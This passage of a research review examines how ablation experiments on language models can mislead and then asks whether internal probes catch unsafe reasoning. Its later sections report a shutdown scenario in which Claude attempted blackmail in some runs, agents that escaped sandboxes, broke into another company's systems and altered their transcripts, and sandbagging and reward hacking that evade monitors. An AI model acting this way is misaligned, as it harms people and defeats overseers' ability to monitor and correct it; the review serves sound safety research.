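The researchers found a similar result in passages where Claude broke its lines at the right column although no numbers appeared in the lens. When they replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, Claude's answer to a question about the line's length changed from 46 to 65, but the line break didn't move.

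Smaller models may not separate these uses as cleanly. In *JLence*, swapping Spanish for French changed the language the models named, but the models also continued the passage in French.

### Which part of the representation carries the effect?

The swaps show that J-lens directions can change an answer, but other parts of the hidden state might do so just as well. To compare them, the Anthropic researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For the concept of China, for example, they averaged hidden states over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made of 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

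They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part of the representation has the larger effect, so variance is a poor guide to what matters for the answer.

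Altering the remainder changed about 25 of the 90 answers (28 per cent). The model may have a second route to the answer outside the J-space, or later layers may use the altered remainder to write the new concept into the J-space, which then changes the answer. Clamping the concept's J-space coordinates to their values from an unaltered run prevents the latter. With the clamp, only about 5 answers changed, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space.

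However, the clamp keeps the original concept in place as well as blocking a route. If the J-space still holds China while the remainder has changed to France, the two conflict, and a swap counts only if the model answers for France. The 6 per cent success rate shows that the remainder rarely overrides the J-space, but the remainder could still contribute to the answer when the two agree. Emptying the J-space of both concepts would be a fairer test of what the remainder can do alone.

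The difference between swapping the J-space component and swapping the remainder was larger when the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category and then name it. Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent of trials, and in none when the J-space was clamped.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

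To test necessity more broadly, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token. They ran light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation, which covered different ranges of layers. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

They did not ablate any direction whose token was among the ten most likely outputs in an unaltered run. Otherwise, the ablation could have removed the answer just as the model was about to write it, and a wrong answer would have shown nothing about the earlier reasoning.

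The near-total loss of accuracy on two-step questions, mentioned earlier, came from the heavy version. On ordinary text, the ablation changed the model's next-token predictions far less. On a set of fourteen tasks, the effects varied widely:

- Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, and judging whether sentences are grammatical.
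- It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on decoding a simple cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia, two-step questions, translation, and writing sonnets.
- On GSM8K, the damage depended on whether the model could write out its working.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) interpret this pattern as a selective impairment of flexible reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the human brain that inspired the paper they comment on.

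The form of the answer could explain part of the pattern, though. Most of the tasks the model could still do after the ablation involve choosing from a few options or copying words from a passage. On a multiple-choice question, the letters A to D are probably all among the ten most likely outputs, so the ablation doesn't remove them. A sonnet or a summary needs many words that aren't yet among the model's likely outputs. Trivia also fits the distinction poorly, since many trivia questions need only one fact.

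The control also has to change the hidden state as much as the ablation does. Removing the ten strongest directions usually changes a hidden state more than removing ten random ones, because the strongest directions make up more of it. In a separate experiment on how Claude describes its own experience, the researchers did use controls that changed the hidden states by the same amount. Those controls had little effect, while the J-space ablation made the descriptions much more detached and mechanical.

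*JLence* shows how much the interpretation of an ablation can depend on the control. In Gemma-2-9b, removing a J-space subspace reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, but removing a random subspace of equal size reduced it by 31.8 per cent. The first result alone is therefore not good evidence that the J-space subspace is necessary for reasoning. More routine abilities fell by 17.4 per cent with the J-space subspace removed and 42.9 per cent with the random one removed, so the J-space ablation was gentler but no more selective.

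That test removed the same 40 directions everywhere, whereas Anthropic's method picked new ones at each token. *JLence* also tried picking new directions at each token in two Qwen models, and reasoning again did not collapse. Selectivity may appear only in larger models, or it may depend on details of Anthropic's method.

Ablating a single concept shows more precisely that whether the model needs a direction depends on the layer as well as the task. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space's useful range left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing "France" from the later layers made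 the model less likely to say it in either case.

An ablation can also remove too little. Nanda points out that a J-lens direction only approximates the model's representation of a concept, so removing the direction leaves part of the concept behind. A stronger intervention could compensate, but it would also add more of the direction's error to the hidden state. If an ability survives the ablation, it may not depend on the concept, or the ablation may have left too much of the concept in place.

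### Why does a written chain survive the ablation?

The GSM8K result comes closest to testing long reasoning. The Anthropic researchers think a written chain withstands the ablation better than a direct answer because the text stores results that the model would otherwise keep in its J-space.

This fits the way a transformer works, but the ablation's exemption for likely outputs may also contribute. Suppose the model has written "21 × 2 =" and is about to write "42". The ablation leaves the direction for 42 in place because 42 is a likely output. When the model answers directly, it doesn't write 42 as a separate step, so the ablation is more likely to remove that direction. Researchers could test whether the exemption matters by keeping the directions for the same intermediate results both when the model writes out its steps and when it answers directly.

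The written steps may instead help because each one is easier. Working out 21 × 2 may be routine enough to use little of the J-space, just as the first addition in the earlier sum seemed to happen outside it. In that case, the chain helps by dividing the problem into simple operations rather than by storing results. The two explanations are hard to separate because writing down 21 both saves the number and leaves a shorter problem to solve.

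The written version also gives the model more chances to recover. If the ablation causes an error in one line, the model can correct it by redoing the calculation in a later line, which it can't do when it answers directly. Comparing ordinary chains with chains that allow no rechecking would show how much rechecking helps.

Under any of these explanations, a developer who suppressed the J-space would interfere mostly with unwritten reasoning and might leave a long written chain largely intact. The near-total collapse on two-step questions therefore doesn't show that the model needs its J-space as much throughout a long chain of thought. But GSM8K problems are short, and a chain of 20,000 tokens may contain many steps that are too hard to do routinely.

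### Removing the structure of a chain

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for a different kind of information in written reasoning, namely which steps depend on which. If step 4 uses the result of step 2, the two are one link apart. If step 5 then uses step 4, it is two links from step 2. The researchers trained a distance probe to recover these numbers from the hidden states:

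distance between steps i and j ≈ ‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

xᵢ and xⱼ are the hidden states for the two steps, reduced to ten numbers each, and B projects them into a space of up to five dimensions. For example, if B mapped two steps to (1, 1) and (1, 3), their estimated distance would be 2. A second probe estimated each step's depth, meaning its distance from the start of the structure.

The researchers developed the method on puzzles about finding the shortest path between points in a small tree. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains, they removed the distance and depth subspaces that the probes had found, six dimensions in all, at one layer. This reduced accuracy, but only about as much as removing the six directions along which the chain's hidden states varied most.

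For GSM8K, another language model read each chain and decided which earlier steps each step depended on. The distance probe recovered this structure poorly. Its correlation with the true distances was 0.29 at best, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of their variation. The researchers then removed the subspaces and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. They did this for the reasoning model and for an ordinary chat model of the same size:

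| Subspace removed | Reasoning model: correct answers lost | Chat model: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75% | 6.23% |
| Depth | 3.02% | 18.36% |
| Distance | 5.49% | 33.77% |
| Depth and distance | 4.40% | 39.02% |

The reasoning model had solved 364 of 400 problems (91 per cent). Removing the distance subspace reduced that number by 20, while removing a random subspace of equal rank reduced it by 10. If we treat the two losses as independent samples, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 5.6 percentage points, so a small effect and almost no effect are both plausible. Removing depth as well as distance reduced the number solved by only 16, less than removing distance alone, which suggests that differences of a few answers don't mean much here.

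These figures also leave out any wrong answers that the ablation corrected. Dawes and colleagues counted changes in both directions on HiBench, a set of tasks about hierarchical structures. In 82 problems about finding a common ancestor in a tree, removing the probe subspace made 16 of the 33 correct answers wrong and corrected 16 of the 49 wrong ones, so accuracy stayed at 40 per cent. Counting only the answers that became wrong would have suggested a serious loss of ability.

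On GSM8K, the chat model lost about 103 of 305 correct answers without the distance subspace and 19 without the random one, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. This doesn't show that the model uses the distance between steps, meaning the number of dependency links between them. The subspace could instead hold a step's position in the chain, which other probes can also read from hidden states. The chat model wrote short chains in which most steps depended on the one just before, so the number of links between two steps was often close to how far apart they were in the text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to remove a subspace that encodes position but not dependence.

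Dawes and colleagues think the chat model was more fragile, not that it represented the structure better. They describe the GSM8K results as exploratory and note that an ablation can also affect information correlated with its target. Without the distance subspace, the reasoning model still solved 344 of the 364 problems it had answered correctly. It may not need that subspace for most grade-school problems, or it may rebuild the missing information in later layers or recover it from the text.

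## When does an ablation fail to show a cause?

An ablation can mislead in two ways. Performance may drop even though the removed component played no part in the task, or stay the same even though the model normally relies on that component. These errors can have several causes, and different controls detect them.

### Directions that are slightly off

As Nanda pointed out for the J-lens, removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind. A small example shows how much. Suppose a hidden state is (10, 0), where the first number is the amount of "France" and the second stands for something unrelated. If the estimated direction is 30 degrees off, then v = (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (0.866, 0.5). The component along v is 8.66, and the ablation gives

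h′ = (10, 0) − 8.66 × (0.866, 0.5) = (2.5, −4.33)

If the ablated direction is θ degrees away from the concept's true direction, the ablation removes a share cos²θ of the concept. It also adds a side effect, in the negative direction of something else, equal to cos θ × sin θ times the concept's size. For a concept of size 10, an ablation with an error of 10 degrees removes 97 per cent of the concept and adds 1.7 units of side effect. At 30 degrees it removes 75 per cent and adds 4.33 units, and at 45 degrees it removes half and adds 5.

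If later layers need only a little of "France", the remaining 2.5 units may be enough, and the concept will seem unnecessary. If the task depends on the second number, the 4.33-unit side effect may cause errors, and the concept will seem necessary even if the model never used it. Removing all 10 units of "France" would require subtracting 11.55 times v, which would raise the side effect to 5.77 units.

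Researchers can check a direction by estimating it twice, from separate halves of the examples. If both estimates are 30 degrees off and their errors are unrelated, the two will be about 41 degrees apart, because the cosine of the angle between them is cos²30° = 0.75. This check misses any error that both halves share, such as a direction meant for France that instead represents "European country". Questions about neighbouring countries can reveal this kind of error. Researchers can also train a new probe on the altered hidden states. If the probe still detects the concept, the ablation has not fully removed it.

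### States that the model never produces

Even if the direction is exactly right, ablating it can create a hidden state that never occurs naturally. The later layers learned only from natural states, so their response to other states may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce an unnatural state. Suppose all the natural states for one category lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that the same problem arises for almost any shape if researchers mix enough pairs. They also tested three common intervention methods, and all three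 produced states that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

A hidden state that the model wouldn't produce naturally is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. For example, if a layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, adding a change v has no effect on the result when Wv = 0, since W(h + v) = Wh. A change is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural states don't use. That pathway may produce the behaviour the researchers predicted, so swapping hidden states can mislead them even when the swap succeeds.

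The risk depends partly on what replaces the removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) lists four options: zero, the component's average value, random noise, and its value on another input. In most networks, a component is never at zero in normal operation. An average can be just as unnatural. If a model represents the days of the year as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which corresponds to no day. McGrath and colleagues consider values from other inputs probably the most principled choice, because each of them occurs naturally. But combining natural values can still produce an unnatural state, as the circle example shows, so researchers also need to measure how far the altered states lie from natural ones. When Grant and colleagues added a penalty for this distance while training an intervention on a 7-billion-parameter model, the states became more natural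 and the intervention was no less accurate.

The strength of an ablation can also make a state unnatural. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on its answer. To test whether this internal signal affects the output, they took the direction d for the correct answer's token and changed the hidden state at the last token before the model wrote a new response:

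h′ = h − α(d·h)d

With α = 1, this is an ordinary ablation. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. If the component along d is 2, setting α = 10 changes it to −18. The model then has a strong signal against the answer rather than no signal.

The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains. On ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles with invented words, the ablation changed whether the answer was right in 11 of 20 cases (55 per cent) at a layer 86 per cent of the way up the network, compared with 10 per cent at the halfway point. With only 20 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the higher rate runs from about 34 to 74 per cent. On GPQA-Diamond, the rate did not exceed 10 per cent in any of the four models tested.

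Some of the altered outputs were incoherent. With α = 5, one response began normally and then kept repeating "umpus", a fragment of the answer. With α = 10, another contained only fragments, while a third had normal sentences but dropped the last letter of the invented words, writing "impu" for "impus". Li and colleagues see the repetition as a direct sign of their intervention's causal effect. It shows that the intervention changed the output, but a model that can't write the answer's name may still have worked out the answer. To tell whether the intervention prevented the model from working out the answer or only from writing it, researchers would need the results for α = 1 alone, a separate count of incoherent responses, and a comparison with random directions that change the hidden state by the same amount.

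### Backups and counterweights

A component can also matter even if removing it does no visible harm. Suppose two attention heads both supply "France". Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each seems unnecessary, but removing both makes the model fail. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found something similar when they asked Gemma 2 2B how many days separate two dates. Removing any single attention head had no effect, but removing the ten most important heads together lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points.

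In self-repair, later components partly compensate for an ablation by changing their output. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for it across ordinary text instead of a few chosen tasks. They found it in many later layers of several models, but the repair was noisy and incomplete, and its size varied between attention heads.

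The name suggests that a backup switches on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the apparent backup was already active. In their account, some later components constantly work against an earlier one. When researchers remove the earlier component, this opposition weakens, which looks like repair. They describe a later component's contribution to the right answer as

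contribution = own + γλ

Here, λ is the strength of the earlier component's signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when researchers replace it with the signal for the opposite answer. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the counterweight contributes −2 in the intact model and −0.5 without the signal. If the earlier component contributes 5 units to the right answer, removing it lowers the total for that answer by only 3.5 units, because the counterweight subtracts 1.5 units less. The ablation would underestimate the earlier component's contribution by 30 per cent, even though no other component had switched on to compensate.

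Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded to the size of the signal as the formula predicts, with 52 counteracting the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half-steps fairly well. A component that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would have produced a bend instead of a line.

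The ratio of 52 to 16 covers only selected directions that write words for "true" or "false", so it doesn't describe the whole network. A one-word verdict is also a narrow test. Real backups may exist elsewhere, especially in a long chain of thought.

Different ablation methods can disagree because they may weaken the same neuron's signal by different amounts. Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average leave different amounts of signal, and the amounts change from prompt to prompt. Testing several ablation strengths avoids this problem. To measure a component's direct effect, researchers can hold later components at the values they had in an unaltered run. To look for backup components, they can remove the likely ones together.

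### Dormant directions

A direction can change a model's answer even if the model never uses it. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda explained how this happens, and the problem is now known as the subspace illusion. It requires two directions. One varies with the concept but doesn't affect later layers. The other, called dormant, stays constant on all natural inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

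Suppose the first number in a hidden state is +1 for France and −1 for China, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0, and later layers would react to any other value. The model gets its real information about the country from somewhere else. The hidden states are therefore (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for China. Now suppose a search settles on the diagonal direction v = (0.707, 0.707). The component along v is 0.707 for France and −0.707 for China. Giving the China state the value from France means adding 1.414 times v:

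h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes only because the swap changed the second number from 0 to 1, and that number never varies in normal use. The swap therefore doesn't show that v carries the country, although it seems to. Ablation has the same flaw, because removing v from the France state gives (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the second number.

The control is to split v into the part that later layers don't use and the part they do, and swap each separately. Swapping only the first number does nothing, because later layers don't use it. Swapping only the second does nothing either, because it is 0 in both states. If v represented the country, swapping only the part that later layers use would change the answer.

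In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition is too broad, because reasonable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and tested their directions. Grant and colleagues point out that any change along a dormant direction is unnatural by definition, and that whether the change is harmful depends on the claim. It is harmless if researchers only want to control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally reaches its answer. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most, because this search can find dormant directions as easily as ones the model normally uses.

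### Information that the model doesn't need

Fadnavis and colleagues used ablation to compare the directions a probe reads with those the model relies on. Their probe could read a date from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation in the day of the year. Yet the model's 42 per cent accuracy on questions about durations fell by only 0.6 percentage points when they removed the probe's directions, no more than when they removed random ones. They then searched the same layer for the four directions whose removal did the most damage, and removing those reduced accuracy to zero.

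The angle between the probe's subspace and the damaging one, which the researchers call the readout–mediator angle, was about 88 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random planes are 88.3 degrees apart on average, so the probe's subspace was no closer to the damaging one than a random subspace would be. The researchers got the same result for single-digit addition and for distances along a number line.

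This is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can accurately read from it. The same study also found that a probe could explain 96 per cent of the variation in dates from the hidden states of an untrained Pythia 1.4B. An untrained network can't be using dates to calculate anything, but its hidden states still differ from one date to another, and a probe can use those differences to predict the date.

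The evidence that the model computes durations in the damaging subspace is weaker. The search looked for damage, so it was bound to find some. Without the subspace, none of the model's responses began with a whole number, so the damage went beyond wrong durations. The log-probability of the correct answer also fell by 69. A model that had only lost the date information could spread its probability evenly over 365 durations, giving the correct one a log-probability of about −5.9. A fall of 69 is far more than lost information would explain, and suggests that the altered states were pushing the model away from the answer.

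The angle also predicts an ablation's effect poorly. The four directions along which the hidden states varied most were 86.7 degrees from the damaging subspace, almost as far as random directions. Removing them still caused a drop of 18.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the probe's directions. The drop for the probe's directions may also have been small because the ablation was at layer 1, where a hidden state still mostly encodes the token itself. The model could probably still recognise "March" without the directions that encode its place in the calendar.

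A monitor can be useful without reading the information that the model uses, as long as its readings agree with that information. Fadnavis and colleagues made the two disagree by altering hidden states so that the damaging subspace shifted by 71 days while the probe's reading was off by less than six days. But they made this change by hand, so it doesn't show how often the two would disagree without intervention.

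Similar doubts apply to models that reason by feeding hidden states back in instead of writing. Earlier work on one such model, Coconut, found signs of a search. As the model worked through a graph puzzle, its hidden states, or "latent thoughts", seemed to hold several possible paths at first and then to favour the right one. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same pattern in a control model that had Coconut's training schedule but used fixed extra tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it fed nothing back. The pattern was just as clear in the control. In a version of Coconut with a disrupted training schedule, the pattern was reversed, yet the model still solved 96 per cent of the puzzles.

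The researchers then removed the latent thoughts, or the extra tokens in the control, and tested the models again:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | GSM8K | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disrupted schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI, another latent-reasoning model | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed extra tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

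On the graph puzzles, Coconut did not need the thoughts in which the search had seemed to take place, but on arithmetic it lost almost four-fifths of its correct answers without its thoughts. The version with the disrupted schedule did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, so the effect of removing them depends on the training even within one task.

Aswal and colleagues leave open whether the thoughts in the graph puzzles do anything. When they amplified the directions in those thoughts to which the model's loss was most sensitive, Coconut's answers changed more often than when they amplified random directions. The model may have another way to solve the puzzles when its thoughts are missing. But the amplification went up to a hundredfold, which may well have created unnatural states. The experiments also used small models with only six latent thoughts, and a separate model for each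 task, so they provide little evidence about what a larger model would need.

### Did the ablation remove a belief or block a word?

*Verbalizable Representations* also uses ablation in a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and then learns that this executive plans to shut it down the same day. The researchers tested whether Claude behaves well in this scenario partly because it recognises that it is being tested. They picked 28 tokens that the J-lens had found in Claude's hidden states during the scenario, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed the J-lens directions for these tokens at every position in all the layers where the lens works.

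In 71 per cent of runs before the ablation and 3 per cent after it, Claude stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs before the ablation and in 13 of the 180 after it. If the ablation had no effect, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the same condition would be about one in 4,000. In most of the other runs after the ablation, Claude still refused, usually saying that blackmail is wrong. The researchers conclude that recognising the test is one cause of Claude's good behaviour here, but not the only one.

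Nanda's simpler explanation is that a J-lens direction represents a disposition to say a word, so removing it may just stop the model from writing that word. Models tend to continue in keeping with what they have already written, so a model that can't write "this is clearly a test" may continue differently. The ablation could then change Claude's behaviour by altering its text, without removing an unspoken belief. Nanda suspects that banning the words from the output would also greatly reduce how often Claude mentions a test.

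He still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 unaltered runs in which it didn't mention a test. If only the absence of the words mattered, blackmail should have been about as common in these runs as after the ablation (7 per cent), which would mean about four attempts. The chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent, which counts against the simplest version of the word-blocking explanation. However, the runs come from only six prompts, and those in which Claude didn't mention a test may have differed in other ways.

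Two experiments could largely decide between the explanations:

| Experiment | Prediction if blocked words are the cause | Prediction if lost recognition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the words from the output and leave the hidden states alone | Blackmail rises about as much as before | Blackmail stays rare |
| Remove the directions only while Claude reads the prompt, then let it write freely | Blackmail stays rare | Blackmail rises |

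The ban would have to cover synonyms, because Claude could otherwise call the scenario a "drill". A low rate of blackmail in the second experiment would be ambiguous, because Claude might recognise the test again while writing. A third explanation is that the ablation damaged Claude's judgement in general. Removing 28 equally active directions unrelated to tests would check for that.

The same concern applies even more strongly to Li and colleagues' ablation, which removed the direction for the answer token itself and so directly affected the model's ability to write the answer.

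### Would harder tasks fail first anyway?

When an ablation destroys one ability and leaves others intact, the lost ability may have had less room for error. Suppose the correct answer scores 5 units above its nearest rival on an easy question and 1 unit above on a hard one. An ablation that narrows both gaps by 2 units makes only the hard answer wrong, even though it affects both questions equally.

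Errors also accumulate over several steps. If an ablation leaves each step with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the model solves a one-step problem 95 per cent of the time but a ten-step problem only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The ablation would then appear to target multi-step reasoning even though it affects every step equally. This could partly explain why removing J-space directions ruined performance on two-step questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Over 1,000 steps, even 99.9 per cent reliability per step gives only a 37 per cent chance of no mistakes, though a written chain allows the model to correct some of them.

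One of Fadnavis and colleagues' controls fits this explanation. They tested Gemma on three other tasks, with 80 questions each, after the same ablation that had ruined its performance on the date questions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on addition and counting, but fell from 37.5 to 27.5 per cent on questions about how many items remain after someone takes some away. The researchers suggest that these questions share a calculation with durations, since both involve finding a difference. But this was the only one of the three tasks on which the intact model did poorly, so its difficulty could also explain the drop.

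Harder tasks don't always fail first. In *JLence*, removing a random subspace from Gemma-2-9B harmed routine abilities more than multi-step reasoning. Difficulty is therefore a rival explanation to test, and researchers have two good ways to test it. They can compare tasks on which the intact model is equally accurate and equally confident. They can also look for a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms task A but spares task B, and another harms B but spares A. Difficulty alone can't produce both results, because the harder task would fail first each time. Fadnavis and colleagues have shown half of a double dissociation. Removing their date subspace spared addition, and a separate search found a subspace whose removal lowered the score on single-digit addition by 68 points. The other half requires testing the date questions with the addition subspace removed.

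### Which controls does a claim need?

The controls depend on the claim. If researchers argue that a component matters because the model got worse without it, they should:

- remove random directions that change the hidden state by the same amount, and compare the results at several strengths;
- replace the component with its value on another input, and measure how far the altered states lie from natural ones;
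- choose the directions and the strength on one set of problems, and report the results on another;
- read the outputs, and count incoherent responses separately from wrong answers;
- compare tasks that the intact model finds equally difficult;
- ban the related words without changing the hidden states, if the result depends on what the model writes.

If they argue that a component doesn't matter because the model did as well without it, they should:

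- train a new probe on the altered states to check that the information has gone;
- remove likely backups at the same time;
- hold later components at their original values, in case a weakened counterweight has hidden the loss.

To argue that a component carries a particular piece of information, researchers also need a swap whose result they predicted. The swap should change the answers that depend on that information and leave related answers unchanged. If they found the direction by searching, they should also swap only the part of it that later layers read, to rule out an effect that comes only from a dormant direction.

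## Can internal monitors catch unsafe reasoning that the text does not show?

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the report in which OpenAI concluded that its current monitor for written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the break-in. The incident therefore supports reading chains of thought, but doesn't show that hidden states would have revealed anything more.

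The agents had also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A probe and a text monitor that reads the chain of thought as the model writes it can both take their readings before an agent can edit any file. An internal monitor is therefore worth adding only if it catches cases that a live text monitor would miss, or catches the same cases using much less compute.

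### Counting what a probe adds

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are unsafe. A text monitor catches 80 of them and falsely flags 45 of the 900 harmless runs (5 per cent). A probe with the same false-alarm rate catches 70. If those 70 are all among the 80, the probe adds nothing. If 15 of them are among the 20 that the text monitor missed, the two together catch 95. The probe's AUROC could be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the probe catches unsafe runs that the text monitor misses.

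Running both monitors can also double the false alarms, from 45 to 90. To compare the pair fairly with a single monitor, researchers would tighten both thresholds until the pair raises only 45 false alarms, then check whether it still catches more than 80 unsafe runs.

A probe may also score well because the text gives the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can), sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the prompt or statements in the chain of thought, AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without stating it. On these models, the probe for bias scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and the probe for sandbagging scored 0.51, which is close to guessing, compared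 with 0.89.

Text monitors also depend on the written reasoning. GPT-5.4 checked one set of agent transcripts for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 82 per cent of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44 per cent when it couldn't. An internal monitor would be most valuable if it could make up part of that difference.

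### A reading at every token

A harmful answer can follow a chain of thought that looks safe. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models risky requests and had WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, judge the responses. In 3 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset, only one of the chain of thought and the answer was classified as harmful.

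The researchers tried to predict a harmful answer from the hidden states of the prompt and the chain. Their probe has a small network φ at about every second layer from the lower or middle part of the model upwards. At each layer, φ turns the hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, and the probe keeps the largest value that each number has reached so far:

u_t = largest values so far in φ(h₁), φ(h₂), …, φ(h_t)

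s_t = w·u_t + b

The sigmoid then converts a weighted sum of the layers' scores into one probability, p_t, for each token t. The sequence of these probabilities is the probe trajectory.

Keeping the largest value of each feature so far gives the probe a memory, but its reading can still fall. Suppose φ gives (0.2, 0.9) at the first token and (0.7, 0.1) at the second, so u goes from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.9). With a single layer, weights of (−2, 1) and b = 0, the score drops from 0.5 to −0.5, and the probability from 0.62 to 0.38. A probe without this memory worked poorly as a running signal. Its reading changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, and its average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.925 for the version with memory.

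The trajectory of readings can distinguish chains that end at the same value. For example, a chain with readings of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 ends at the same value as one with readings of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. But the first chain peaked at 0.9 and then fell by 0.6, so the model may have considered something harmful and dropped it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues calculated dozens of trajectory features, including the average, the slope, the largest fall, the share of tokens above 0.7, and the jump between the end of the prompt and the start of the chain. They used these features to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict harm.

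The next table compares AUROCs. The text judge is the best of three language models that read the reasoning chain. The researchers trained the probe and the trajectory classifier on the WildGuard collection, so Aegis tests them on data from outside their training set.

| Model | WildGuard: text judge | WildGuard: last reading | WildGuard: trajectory | Aegis: last reading | Aegis: trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
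| R1-Llama-8B | 0.852 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.863 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.833 | 0.945 | 0.963 | 0.789 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.726 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.878 | 0.956 | 0.968 | 0.720 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.750 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.802 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.791 | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.462 | 0.835 |

The probe beats the text judge for every model, but the comparison is uneven. The judge received only the chain, while the probe's hidden states also covered the user's request, which is a strong clue to whether an answer could be harmful. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the judge had only written instructions. With 46 to 86 million parameters, these probes are also large enough to do some interpretation themselves, unlike the simple weighted sum described at the start. A text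 classifier of similar size, trained on the same requests and chains, would be a fairer comparison.

Using the trajectory instead of the last reading helps most where the last reading scores worst. The researchers tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, and the last reading scored below 0.70 in 34 of them. The trajectory scored higher in all 34, by 21.7 points on average. The two Gemma models account for much of the gain on Aegis, while the average for the other five models rises from 0.77 to 0.82.

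The probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, which is worse than guessing. It ranked harmless cases above harmful ones 69 per cent of the time, and reversing its output would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier corrected this without using any labels from Aegis. This is useful because a developer with a new kind of data wouldn't know that the probe needed reversing. But correcting a probe that failed on new data doesn't show that the classifier can detect an intention that the text hides.

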